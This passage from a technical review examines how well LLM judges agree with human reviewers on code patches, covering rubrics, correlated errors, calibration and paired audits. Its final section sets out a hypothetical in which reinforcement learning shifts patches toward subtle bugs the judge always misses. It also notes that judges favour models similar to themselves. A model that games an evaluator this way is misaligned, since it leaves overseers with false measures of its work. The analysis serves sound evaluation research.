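| Added to the prompt | What the judge could learn |
|---|---|
| Another file that calls `clock.sleep` | The project has its own function for waiting, but using it may be optional |
| An old review comment asking for `clock.sleep` | A reviewer once objected to the same thing |
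| The contributor guide | The patch breaks a rule |

Neighbouring code could also mislead the judge. If it sees an old file that still calls `time.sleep`, the patch will look consistent with the project.

Violations of a repository's conventions are often small. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to Django, a Python web framework, that passed every test but used `assertTrue` in a test, although Django's guidelines require `assertIs` for checking true and false values. In the Lightning-AI project, a reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match the existing code. Zhang and colleagues, who built the c-CRAB benchmark, use that request as an example of what a review tool can't easily infer from a patch. The tools they tested rarely raised issues of maintainability, design or documentation. METR's maintainers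 also counted departures from a project's standards as a code-quality reason for rejecting patches.

General knowledge of good practice isn't enough, because projects have different rules. Truong and colleagues collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of the 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories. Only 12 of these rules closely resembled a rule in another project, although the comparison relied on shared words, so it would miss the same rule worded differently. Some rules conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one.

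A judge that sees only the diff can't check some of these rules. Seventy-seven of the 823 rules concern commits or the use of AI tools. Others concern how the developer worked, such as whether they ran the tests before committing. When coding agents fixed an issue but broke rules, about half of the violations appeared only in the record of their work.

### Reasons for refusal that aren't in the code

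Maintainers reject some pull requests for reasons unrelated to code quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop", a term for low-value AI-generated work. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories. Maintainers had merged only 11, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours.

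The researchers read the discussions and recorded the reasons maintainers gave, sometimes several for one pull request. The table lists reasons a judge shown only the code couldn't check, or could check only in part. Two repositories, `huggingface/transformers` and `pallets/click`, supplied about 42% of the data, so the last column excludes them.

| Reason for refusal | All repositories | Without the two largest |
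|---|---|---|
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Didn't show that anyone had checked the change | 67 | 64 |
| The author stopped responding | 20 | 16 |
| Someone had already fixed the issue | 18 | 7 |
| The issue belonged to another contributor | 15 | 4 |

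A judge might catch missing tests and some guideline violations, such as wrong code style. The other six rows account for 30% of the 1,161 reasons maintainers gave, or 26% without the two largest repositories. In another 439 cases, they gave no reason, and in 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated.

Even reasons that concern the code can depend on knowledge of the project. Maintainers called 92 changes pointless, for instance because they modified code that the project was phasing out. Another 46 were speculative, such as protection against a fault that can't occur in practice. An LLM judge without the context to rule out that fault might count the protection in the patch's favour.

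Such refusals are one reason merge decisions are a noisy reference. Suppose maintainers refuse 100 pull requests, 30 of them because of duplicates, AI policies or the author's history, and the code in those 30 is sound. A judge that assessed code perfectly would accept all 30, so its false acceptance rate measured against merge decisions would be 30%. Researchers could exclude such refusals, but only where the maintainer gave a reason.

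The slop study can't show how common these refusals are among ordinary pull requests, because Raskin and colleagues included only work that maintainers had already marked as slop. A maintainer who suspects AI may also refuse a pull request more quickly and explain less. Still, the reasons show that a judge would need the project's policies, its open issues and the author's history to predict some decisions.

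### Giving a model the repository's rules

Some evaluations already give the judge more than the patch. The judge in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) receives a description of the repository and scores each patch on clarity, design and fit with the repository. The prompt tells the judge not to assume that code it can't see doesn't exist, and to leave test coverage and change discipline out of its scores. Maintainers in the slop study refused 67 pull requests for insufficient checking and 37 for being too large or too small, so a judge that followed this prompt could still disagree with them.

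Past reviews can supply conventions that aren't in any guide. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) describes a benchmark that extracts design requirements from old review discussions and uses a model to check whether new patches meet them. A requirement may be spread across several pull requests, so a judge given one old comment may see only part of it. *SWE-Gate* (2026) also starts from reviewers' requests but turns them into tests. In one example, a patch to the Python library Pydantic could add the requested feature and still fail a compatibility requirement that a reviewer had raised.

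Truong and colleagues gave coding agents a project's written rules in two ways. In one condition, the agents got links to the project's documentation and instructions to read it. In the other, they got a file listing all the rules. The list raised the share of applicable rules the agents followed by an average of 8.75 percentage points. The table shows the averages for four models using OpenHands.

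| Kind of rule | Links to documentation | List of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 63% | 90% |
| Pull request descriptions and release notes | 40% | 59% |
| Use of AI tools | 21% | 31% |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |

The list helped most with commits, where the rules are often too arbitrary for a model to guess. It hardly affected style, probably because models already write in the usual style of the language. Part of the gain came from having the rules at hand, since the agents with links tried to open the documentation in only 29% of runs. Even with the list in the prompt, agents broke about a third of the applicable rules. A judge might also benefit from such a list, but the experiment doesn't test that.

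A script can check some rules without an LLM judge. Truong and colleagues wrote a small one for each of the 823 rules, such as a script that checks whether the first line of a commit message exceeds SymPy's limit of 71 characters. A script gives the same answer every time, but it can implement the rule incorrectly. Two experienced annotators reviewed 150 of the scripts and accepted 87%.

Researchers could directly test whether conventions improve a judge by giving it the same patches with and without the repository's rules, then comparing both sets of verdicts with those of the repository's maintainers. In *LAURA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on writing review comments. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 the pull request's description, more of the surrounding code, detailed instructions and people's comments on similar changes. Four experienced developers then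 compared the models' comments on 384 changes with the original reviewers' comments.

| Model | Full match, diff only | Full match, with the additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 13.5% | 18.5% |

Agreement with the repositories' reviewers rose, but most comments still didn't fully match. Only part of the gain came from the past reviews. Leaving them out while keeping the other additions lowered GPT-4o's rate from 20.0% to about 18.2%, a difference of roughly seven comments that could be due to chance. Some of the past reviews also came from other repositories. For each change of up to 2,048 tokens, the system looked for one similar example in the same repository and one in the same programming language. For longer changes, it used only the same-language example, which could come from a project with different rules.

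The result contrasts with SWE-PRBench, where adding file content and test outlines lowered the models' scores. Kumar, who built that benchmark, considers the two findings compatible because the benefit of context depends on how carefully someone selects it. The LAURA experiment selected past reviews by code similarity, which may miss the relevant convention. In the exchange-rate example, the most similar past change might be another download function, while the comment about `clock.sleep` might be on a change to the login screen.

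## What raises agreement between judges and reviewers?

Reviewers of the same patch may disagree because they have different ideas of what a good fix must do, and an LLM judge may apply yet another standard. Writing down the requirements before anyone reviews the patch produces the largest well-measured improvement in agreement. Narrower questions and reference solutions also seem to help. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

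### A shared rubric

Shi and colleagues studied patches that an AI agent at Google wrote for bugs in C++, Go and Java code. Google's sanitizers, which detect faults such as uninitialised memory while a program runs, had reported the bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug, so the raters had to decide whether it was also a valid fix.

Shi and colleagues report a low Fleiss' kappa of 0.307 from a pilot with 52 patches for five bugs. Three of the researchers each wrote a rubric from the bug report and the developer's fix, then accepted or rejected every patch. They also judged the same patches with a colleague's rubric.

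| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two raters, each with their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One rater, with two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters, with the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Two people using the same rubric agreed with each other more often than one person agreed with their own earlier judgments after switching rubrics. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about the requirements rather than the code.

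The three raters then designed a rubric template that covers the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. For one bug, where new code read an uninitialised value, the rubric specifies which value the patch must set and where, and rules out a workaround in the test. Three new raters used rubrics in this format to rate the same 52 patches and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

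For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs, and people edited them. They changed 44 of the drafts, and the median edit was 14% of the draft's length. Most edits were deletions. In 31 drafts, the editors removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. Ten drafts followed the developer's fix too closely, and nine contained errors such as a wrong explanation of the bug.

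Three of the researchers then used the edited rubrics to rate 115 patches for 48 bugs. They were unanimous on 81, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, still below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. They discussed the other 34 until they agreed, and in total rated 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same patches from the bug description and the edited rubric.

In the next table, precision is the share of patches accepted by the judge that were valid, and recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepted. The error counts and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

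| | All 115 patches | 81 unanimous patches | 34 contested patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| False acceptances | 22 of 71 (31%) | 8 of 46 (17%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| False rejections | 3 of 44 (7%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

### Why clear cases flatter a judge

The judge was wrong on 44% of the contested patches but only 12% of the unanimous ones. Leaving out the contested patches raises its kappa from 0.57 to 0.75 without changing any of its verdicts. A team that uses the judge can't leave them out, because identifying them would require several people to review every patch.

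Dropping the contested patches also raises the human raters' agreement with the consensus. On the unanimous patches, every rater matches the consensus by definition, so their kappa is 1, compared with the judge's 0.75. On all 115 patches, the individual raters' kappa with the consensus averaged 0.76, compared with the judge's 0.57. This second comparison somewhat favours the raters, because they helped form the consensus, but the judge's kappa is lower on both sets.

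Shi and colleagues point out that 14 of the judge's 22 false acceptances were on patches that people also found difficult. This makes the mistakes more understandable, but the judge still tended to accept contested patches. It accepted 22 of the 34, while the raters accepted only nine after discussion.

People and the judge had trouble with similar things.

| Cause | Judge's errors | Disagreements among people |
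|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 10 | 15 |
| Differed over unnecessary changes | 9 | 9 |
| Ambiguous or incomplete rubric | 6 | 8 |
| Differed over whether the code worked | 0 | 2 |

Shi and colleagues propose a general rule that a patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. This would probably raise agreement, because it settles a policy question on which reasonable reviewers differ. Catching the overlooked requirements would take a better judge or a more careful reader.

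### How much the editing added

The researchers also tested the judge with the unedited drafts, with drafts Gemini wrote without the template, and with the developer's fix instead of a rubric. The error rates below are again calculated from the paper's precision and recall on all 115 patches.

| The judge received | Kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 31% | 7% |
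| Unedited rubric | 0.38 | 27% | 34% |
| Developer's fix | 0.39 | 41% | 16% |
| Rubric written without the template | 0.29 | 49% | 18% |

Human editing of the rubrics mainly stopped the judge from rejecting good patches. This makes sense, because the editors mostly removed requirements that a valid fix didn't need to meet. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.65 because the judge accepted many more good patches. The paper cites this rise as evidence that editing also prevented wrong acceptances, but the figures imply 22 wrong acceptances with the edited rubrics and 19 with the drafts.

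The comparison favors the edited rubrics because the human raters used the same rubrics to label the patches. If a rubric contained a questionable requirement, the judge and the raters would both apply it and agree. The gain from 0.38 to 0.57 therefore shows that the judge can apply people's written standards more faithfully. Maintainers who had never seen the rubrics might agree with the judge less.

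The method suits a benchmark better than everyday review. The Google agent had written 20 patches for each bug, so one rubric could be reused for many verdicts. A team that reviews a single pull request for each issue might spend as long editing the rubric as reading the patch. Shi and colleagues haven't measured the time their method saves, although they plan to. Rules that apply to every change, such as a repository's conventions, would take less work because the team would write them only once.

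### Narrower questions

A rubric divides a broad question into specific ones. Some judges have agreed well with people on a single specific question, without a separate rubric for each item.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build whole programs from written specifications. (This is a different Lu from the one who studied review comments.) Tests determine 80% of an agent's score. The rest comes from a review in which scripts check for plain violations, such as using a forbidden library, and an LLM judge checks for subtler ones. On yes/no decisions about whether a submission broke a stated requirement, the judge matched the majority of human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710. These figures imply chance agreement of about 49%, so a lopsided sample doesn't explain the high raw agreement.

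Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, asked whether one pull request had fixed a fault that an earlier one introduced. They first filtered for likely pairs, in which the later pull request was a bug fix, was merged within 30 days in the same repository, and edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs and agreed on 45, with a kappa of 0.77. They used those 45 to develop a prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, and one of them then labelled 100 new pairs to check its verdicts. An agent had written the earlier pull request in 50 of the new pairs, and a person had written it in the other 50. On the agent pairs, the judge's kappa with that researcher was 0.78. In each group, 27 of the judge's 30 "fix" verdicts were right.

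The judge appears to match human agreement on this question, but the samples provide little evidence about the fixes it missed, because each sample of 50 included only 20 "not a fix" verdicts. About 2,300 of the roughly 2,560 agent pairs had no "fix" label. If only 5% of those pairs were fixes, the study would have missed about 115, compared with the 263 it found.

Open-ended verdicts have often done much worse. GPT-4-turbo's kappa with test results was 0.10 to 0.21 when it judged whether functions were correct, and the judges at Beko couldn't predict which comments engineers would act on. But those studies used older models, different material and different reference standards, so the contrast probably exaggerates the effect of how the question is asked.

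*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* offers a fairer comparison because the same judges checked the same 200 agent runs. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with people much more on which files the agent had read than on whether it had done everything the user asked. The other two judges' agreement with people was close to chance on both questions, so a narrow question doesn't help every judge.

In *ProjDevBench*, Lu and colleagues report a strong correlation between the judge's readability scores and people's, even though readability is an open-ended quality. But a correlation can't be compared directly with the kappa for rule violations, so the two results don't show whether the judge was better at one task than the other.

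### Reference solutions

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* gave the judge a known vulnerability to compare each finding with, and the judge nearly always agreed with people. The researchers also checked every match the judge accepted in the full evaluation and found only one false acceptance.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) tested a judge on a harder comparison. A merge conflict arises when two developers change the same lines in separate copies of the code, and someone has to decide how to combine the changes. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the conflict, a proposed resolution and the developer's own resolution. It decided whether the proposal was an acceptable match in meaning, even if the code differed. Shen compared its verdicts with human labels on 292 resolutions from five conventional merge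 tools.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 117 | 64 |
| People reject | 0 | 111 |

The judge made no false acceptances (0 out of 111), giving a precision of 100%, although a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 3% would also fit that result. It rejected 35% of the resolutions that people considered acceptable, giving a recall of 64.6%. Some of those rejections may stem from flaws in the data, because in a minority of cases the proposal and the developer's resolution covered different amounts of code. Kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.58.

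Shen concludes that every acceptance is trustworthy, so the judge can only underestimate how well language models resolve conflicts. But another result in the same paper casts doubt on this: the judge graded 132 resolutions by two language models and accepted four of the five that failed an automatic structural check. Of those five, three didn't parse as Java and two declared something twice.

The perfect precision was measured on merge tools' output, and language models may make different mistakes. Missing context could also explain the errors. The structural check inserts each resolution into the complete file, while the judge is given only the conflicting section, so it can't detect a clash with a declaration elsewhere. Shen recommends leaving structural correctness to an automatic check. A parser takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, so there is little reason to use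 a model to check whether code parses.

A reference can be a set of tests instead of a solution. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3 Opus to predict, without running any code, whether patches for 300 SWE-bench issues would pass their tests. In the most elaborate version, the judge saw the patch with one hidden test at a time, and the patch counted as a success only if the judge expected it to pass every test. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

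| The judge saw the patch and | F1 | Share of patches labelled successful | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue | 47% | 31% | 0.01 |
| All the hidden tests at once | 49% | 31% | 0.05 |
| The golden patch | 59% | 31% | 0.39 |
| The hidden tests, one at a time | 82% | 69% | 0.14 |

The paper concludes that judging one test at a time works far better than the alternatives. However, the last row can't use the same labels as the other rows, because its share of successful patches is more than twice as high. F1 rises with that share, so a script that accepted every patch would get an F1 of about 82% in the last row, the same as the judge, and about 48% in the others.

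The results for single tests also suggest that the judge added little. It predicted 84.8% of them correctly, but about 85% of the tests passed, so predicting a pass every time would have been about as accurate. Even after the researchers adjusted its verdicts, it identified only about 10% of the failing tests. By the Youden index, the golden patch helped most.

A golden patch, the developer's own fix, shows only one way to solve the problem. In the Google study, the golden patch alone gave a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.57 for an edited rubric, which states what any valid fix must do. Both the patch and the rubric require someone to have already solved the problem, which is normal in a benchmark but not in a new pull request.

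### Several prompts for one model

A team can also combine several verdicts. SWE-Judge, from *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, has one model, GPT-4o mini, grade the same item in several ways. The model may score the code directly, reconsider its first score, or compare the code with a reference solution. It may also write tests and predict whether the code would pass them, or list the reference's essential properties and check the code for each one. SWE-Judge chooses, from 57 combinations of these methods, the one that best matches human scores on ten labelled examples, then averages the scores from the methods in that combination.

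The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the human scores. This correlation is based on how often two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order.

| Items graded | One simple prompt | All methods averaged | Selected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches (APR-Assess) | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Generated code (CoNaLa) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Generated code (Card2Code) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
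| Code summaries (Summary-Assess) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The gain on patches is very large, but averaging may not be the main reason. The simple prompt is only a request for a correctness score, while most of the other methods include detailed instructions and a reference solution. Results for each method alone would show how much combining them adds. Ten examples is also a small sample for choosing among 57 teams, so another ten might have led to a different team and a smaller gain.

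### Why more judges may add little

Suppose three judges are each correct on 80% of patches. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct on about 90% of patches. If they always make the same errors, the vote is correct on only 80%.

Real judges fall between these extremes. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

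independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many judges a team adds, the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 4.9 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

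Judges can be unanimous and still wrong, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where all nine erred on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole set. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds doesn't remove the shared errors, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Neither paper tested code. The judges compared general chatbot answers in one and classified how two sentences relate in the other, so their errors could be more or less correlated on patches.

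Judges seem likely to make the same errors in code review whenever they lack the same information. In the timeout example, every judge that sees only the diff has good reason to accept the patch, so ten acceptances are no stronger evidence than one. Voting can remove random errors, but these were uncommon in Li's study, where the judges usually gave the same verdict on repeated runs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A panel of the strongest judges could therefore be less independent than its size suggests, and it might favour code from similar models.

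### Agreement between models as a warning sign

Agreement between judges can still help a team decide whether a task suits LLM judges at all. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) gave models ten tasks that people had already done. The table shows average Krippendorff's alphas for five tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.

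| Task | Between people | Between people and models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name suit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is a code summary accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Is a code summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a change resolve a bug-finding tool's warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Across the ten tasks, models tended to agree more with people on tasks where they also agreed more with each other (rank correlation 0.65). Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a team first run several models and measure how often they agree, which requires no human labels beyond a few examples for the prompt. If alpha is above 0.5, a model can replace one human rating per item.

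Low agreement between models is a more useful signal than high agreement, because models that agree may share a mistake or a preference. When models contradict one another, as they did on the tool warnings, at least some must be wrong. On conciseness, the models agreed closely with one another but hardly at all with people, although people didn't agree much with one another either. The correlation rests on only ten tasks, seven of them from two datasets.

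The failure on tool warnings shows that a narrow question isn't always enough to produce agreement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues asked a similar question, whether one change had fixed another, and their judge did well. That judge was a much newer model, and the answer may also have been easier to find in the material it received.

Ahmed and colleagues advise against replacing more than one human rating per item. Models agree with one another more than people do on most of these tasks, so each extra model would raise the overall agreement and make the labels look more reliable, even though they would reflect people's opinions less.

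### Sending doubtful cases to people

When a task only partly suits models, a team can use the judge for the easier items and people for the rest. Ahmed and colleagues selected items by GPT-4's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its own answer. On the tool warnings, GPT-4 could replace one of the two human ratings on the most confident half of the items without a statistically significant fall in agreement, which would save a quarter of the human work. However, a fall in agreement could be large enough to matter but too small to detect in 200 items.

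GPT-4's confidence wasn't reliable enough for it to replace people altogether. On most of the tasks, GPT-4 sometimes disagreed with the majority of people even on the 10% of items where it was most confident.

A team can also have people check only the patches the judge accepts. In the Google study, they would read 63 patches instead of 115. They would catch all 22 false acceptances if they judged as the consensus did, but the team would lose three valid patches among the 52 that the judge rejected. With Shen's judge, people should check the rejections instead, because it never accepted a bad resolution from the merge tools but was wrong in 64 of its 175 rejections.

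## Is a judge that agrees with people good enough to compare models or to train them?

A judge's agreement with human reviewers is measured on one set of patches. When a team uses the judge to compare two versions of a coding agent, the new version's patches may contain different mistakes. Training increases this risk, because it changes the model in whatever way raises the judge's scores. In both cases, the judge's error rates can change even though the judge stays the same.

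### What a judge does to the difference between two versions

Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's patches are good, by whatever reference the team trusts. The judge accepts a share $f$ of the bad patches (its false acceptance rate) and has a Youden index of $J$, so it accepts $f + J$ of the good ones. The share of all patches that it accepts is then

$$q = p(f + J) + (1 - p)f = f + Jp$$

If $f$ and $J$ are the same for the old and new versions, the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by the Youden index:

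$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = J\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

The judge's acceptance rate moves in the same direction as an agent's true success rate, but by less. GPT-6 Sol's median error rates on SWE-bench patches were 40% for false acceptance and 22.2% for false rejection, which gives $J$ = 0.778 − 0.40 = 0.378. If an agent's true success rate rises from 60% to 65%, this judge's acceptance rate rises by only about 1.9 points, from 62.7% to 64.6%. Detecting a 1.9-point difference takes roughly seven times as many tasks as detecting a 5-point one.

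If the error rates differ between versions, the judged difference has an extra part, $\delta$:

$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = J_{\text{old}}\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + \delta, \qquad \delta = p_{\text{new}}\,\Delta a + (1 - p_{\text{new}})\,\Delta f$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the change in the judge's acceptance rate for good patches and $\Delta f$ is the change for bad ones. In the table, false rejection stays at 22.2% and only false acceptance varies.

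| True change in success rate | False acceptance, old version | False acceptance, new version | Judged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 40% | 40% | +1.9 points |
| 60% to 65% | 40% | 50% | +5.4 points |
| None (60%) | 40% | 50% | +4.0 points |
| 60% to 65% | 40% | 34.6% | 0 |
| 60% to 65% | 40% | 30% | −1.6 points |

The 5.4 points in the second row are close to the truth only because two errors happen to cancel. With the same error rates in the third row, the judge reports a 4-point improvement that doesn't exist. A 10-point change in false acceptance is realistic, since judges' acceptance rate for failed patches was over 20 points higher for the stronger SWE-bench agents than for the weaker ones.

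### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li tested how much this matters in practice with 20 pairs of successive public versions from the same SWE-bench submissions. Most were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the others changed the scaffold, the reasoning effort or the model variant. Three judges assessed each pair, for a total of 60 comparisons. For each comparison, Li calculated two 95% intervals for the difference in success rate, one from the tests and one from the judge's verdicts, and recorded whether each showed the new version to be better, worse or neither.

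The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, putting about 86% to 90% of agent pairs in the same order as the tests did (Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79). Successive versions are harder to tell apart, because half of the true differences were under five points.

| Judge | Decisions that differed from the tests | Average error in the difference | Average error after reusing the old version's calibration |
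|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |
| All three | 11 of 60 | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |

GPT-6 Sol was the best of the three at telling good patches from bad ones but had the largest average error when comparing versions. A higher Youden index on individual patches therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate comparison.

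In eight of the 11 differing decisions, the judge's scores showed an improvement that the tests didn't confirm, and in the other three the tests detected an improvement that the judge's scores didn't. For example, changing the settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved its test-based success rate by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The gain was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals excluded zero. The tests' own estimate was positive in six of the eight cases, so some of these improvements were probably real.

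Eleven differing decisions is fewer than expected from a judge with the same error rates for every version. In Li's simulations, such a judge differed from the tests about a third of the time, mainly because it shrinks the differences between versions, making them easy to miss. The real judges tended to favour the newer version, which counteracted the shrinkage. On average, their changing error rates added 6.8 points to the judged difference and the shrinkage removed about 4, leaving a net bias of 2.8 points towards the new version. A team can't assume these errors will cancel out when it judges its own upgrade.

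None of the 60 comparisons confidently picked the worse coding agent, but one comparison in Li's tests of customer-service agents did. GPT-4o's completion rate on retail tasks was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to a check of the final database, but 17.8 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often broke this rule, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The database check didn't cover the rule. A code judge that enforced a repository's conventions could reverse a test-based comparison in the same way, and maintainers might agree with the judge.

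### Reusing the old version's calibration

A team may already know the judge's error rates on the old version, because people or tests have labelled that version's patches. It could then try to correct the new version's score by solving the first equation for $p$, a method that Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical tests in 1978:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{q_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

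This correction undoes the shrinkage exactly if the error rates haven't changed; otherwise, the estimate is off by $\delta / J_{\text{old}}$. In the example with no true improvement, the judge accepts 66.7% of the new version's patches, and the correction gives (0.667 − 0.40)/0.378, or about 70.6%. The correction therefore increases the false gain from 4.0 points to 10.6.

The correction made 59 of Li's 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In 35% of the comparisons, it produced an impossible success rate, below 0% or above 100%. Part of the increase in error comes from dividing sampling noise by a small Youden index, but in simulations with constant error rates, the average error grew only by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. Claude Opus 5.5's error rose less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points, but it judged only a partial sample.

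### Auditing a comparison

Li recommends a paired audit. The judge grades both versions' patches for every task. The team then draws some tasks at random and gets trustworthy labels for both versions on each of them, by running tests or asking experts. The estimated difference is

$$\hat{D} = \bar{d}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar{z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{z}_{\text{audit}})$$

where $\bar{d}_{\text{audit}}$ is the labelled difference on the audited tasks, $\bar{z}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{z}_{\text{audit}}$ are the judged differences on all tasks and on the audited ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets.

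Suppose a team audits a random 80 of 250 tasks. On those 80, the new version leads by 6 points according to the labels and 8 points according to the judge. The judge's scores give it a lead of only 5 points on all 250, which suggests that the random draw favoured the new version. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the estimate becomes 6 + 0.2 × (5 − 8) = 5.4 points. Because the draw is random, the term in brackets averages zero over many audits, however biased the judge is. Using a bad judge may therefore be wasted effort, but it doesn't bias the result as long as the team fixes $\lambda$ in advance. Choosing $\lambda$ from a small audit can make the interval slightly too narrow.

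The judge saved very little labelling on the coding agents. With 80 audited tasks, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with the judge at its best weight. Labelling about five more tasks would have narrowed it as much. Giving the judge full weight widened the interval to 19.8 points. Using the judge alone was worse still, because its nominal 95% intervals contained the difference measured by the tests only 80% of the time.

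The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues. Only issues that exactly one version solves show which is better, and the judges were worse at telling good patches from bad ones on those. Labelling every task in a benchmark may not be enough either. If two versions' outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and their true success rates differ by 5 percentage points, Li estimates that a team needs about 778 labelled tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on future work. A judge as informative as the typical one in the coding study would reduce that to about 743, still more than the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Li suggests using judges to decide which comparisons to audit.

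### How training uses a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each task, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, converts each score $s_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. Adding two points to every score doesn't change the normalized values, so a judge that is equally lenient to all answers does no harm in training, although it would be a poor choice for deciding which patches to merge. Training depends on how the judge orders and spaces the answers to the same task, and the usual agreement figures don't measure that.

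*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can agree fairly well with a reference overall but much less when comparing answers to the same prompt. On 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers. When the judge chose the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved, partly because 67% of pairs had tied scores. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised this share from 21% to 61%. These were general chat answers, but judges that scored contest programs one at a time also produced many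 ties.

### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 patches. Of these, 60 are good, and the judge accepts them all. Another 16 have a subtle bug that the judge always misses, and 24 have an obvious bug that it always catches. Training then removes the obvious bugs, but only 12 of those 24 patches become good, and the other 12 end up with a subtle bug.

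| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 60 | 72 |
| Patches with a subtle bug | 16 | 28 |
| Patches with an obvious bug | 24 | 0 |
| Accepted by the judge | 76% | 100% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 100% |
| Judge's verdict is right | 84% | 72% |

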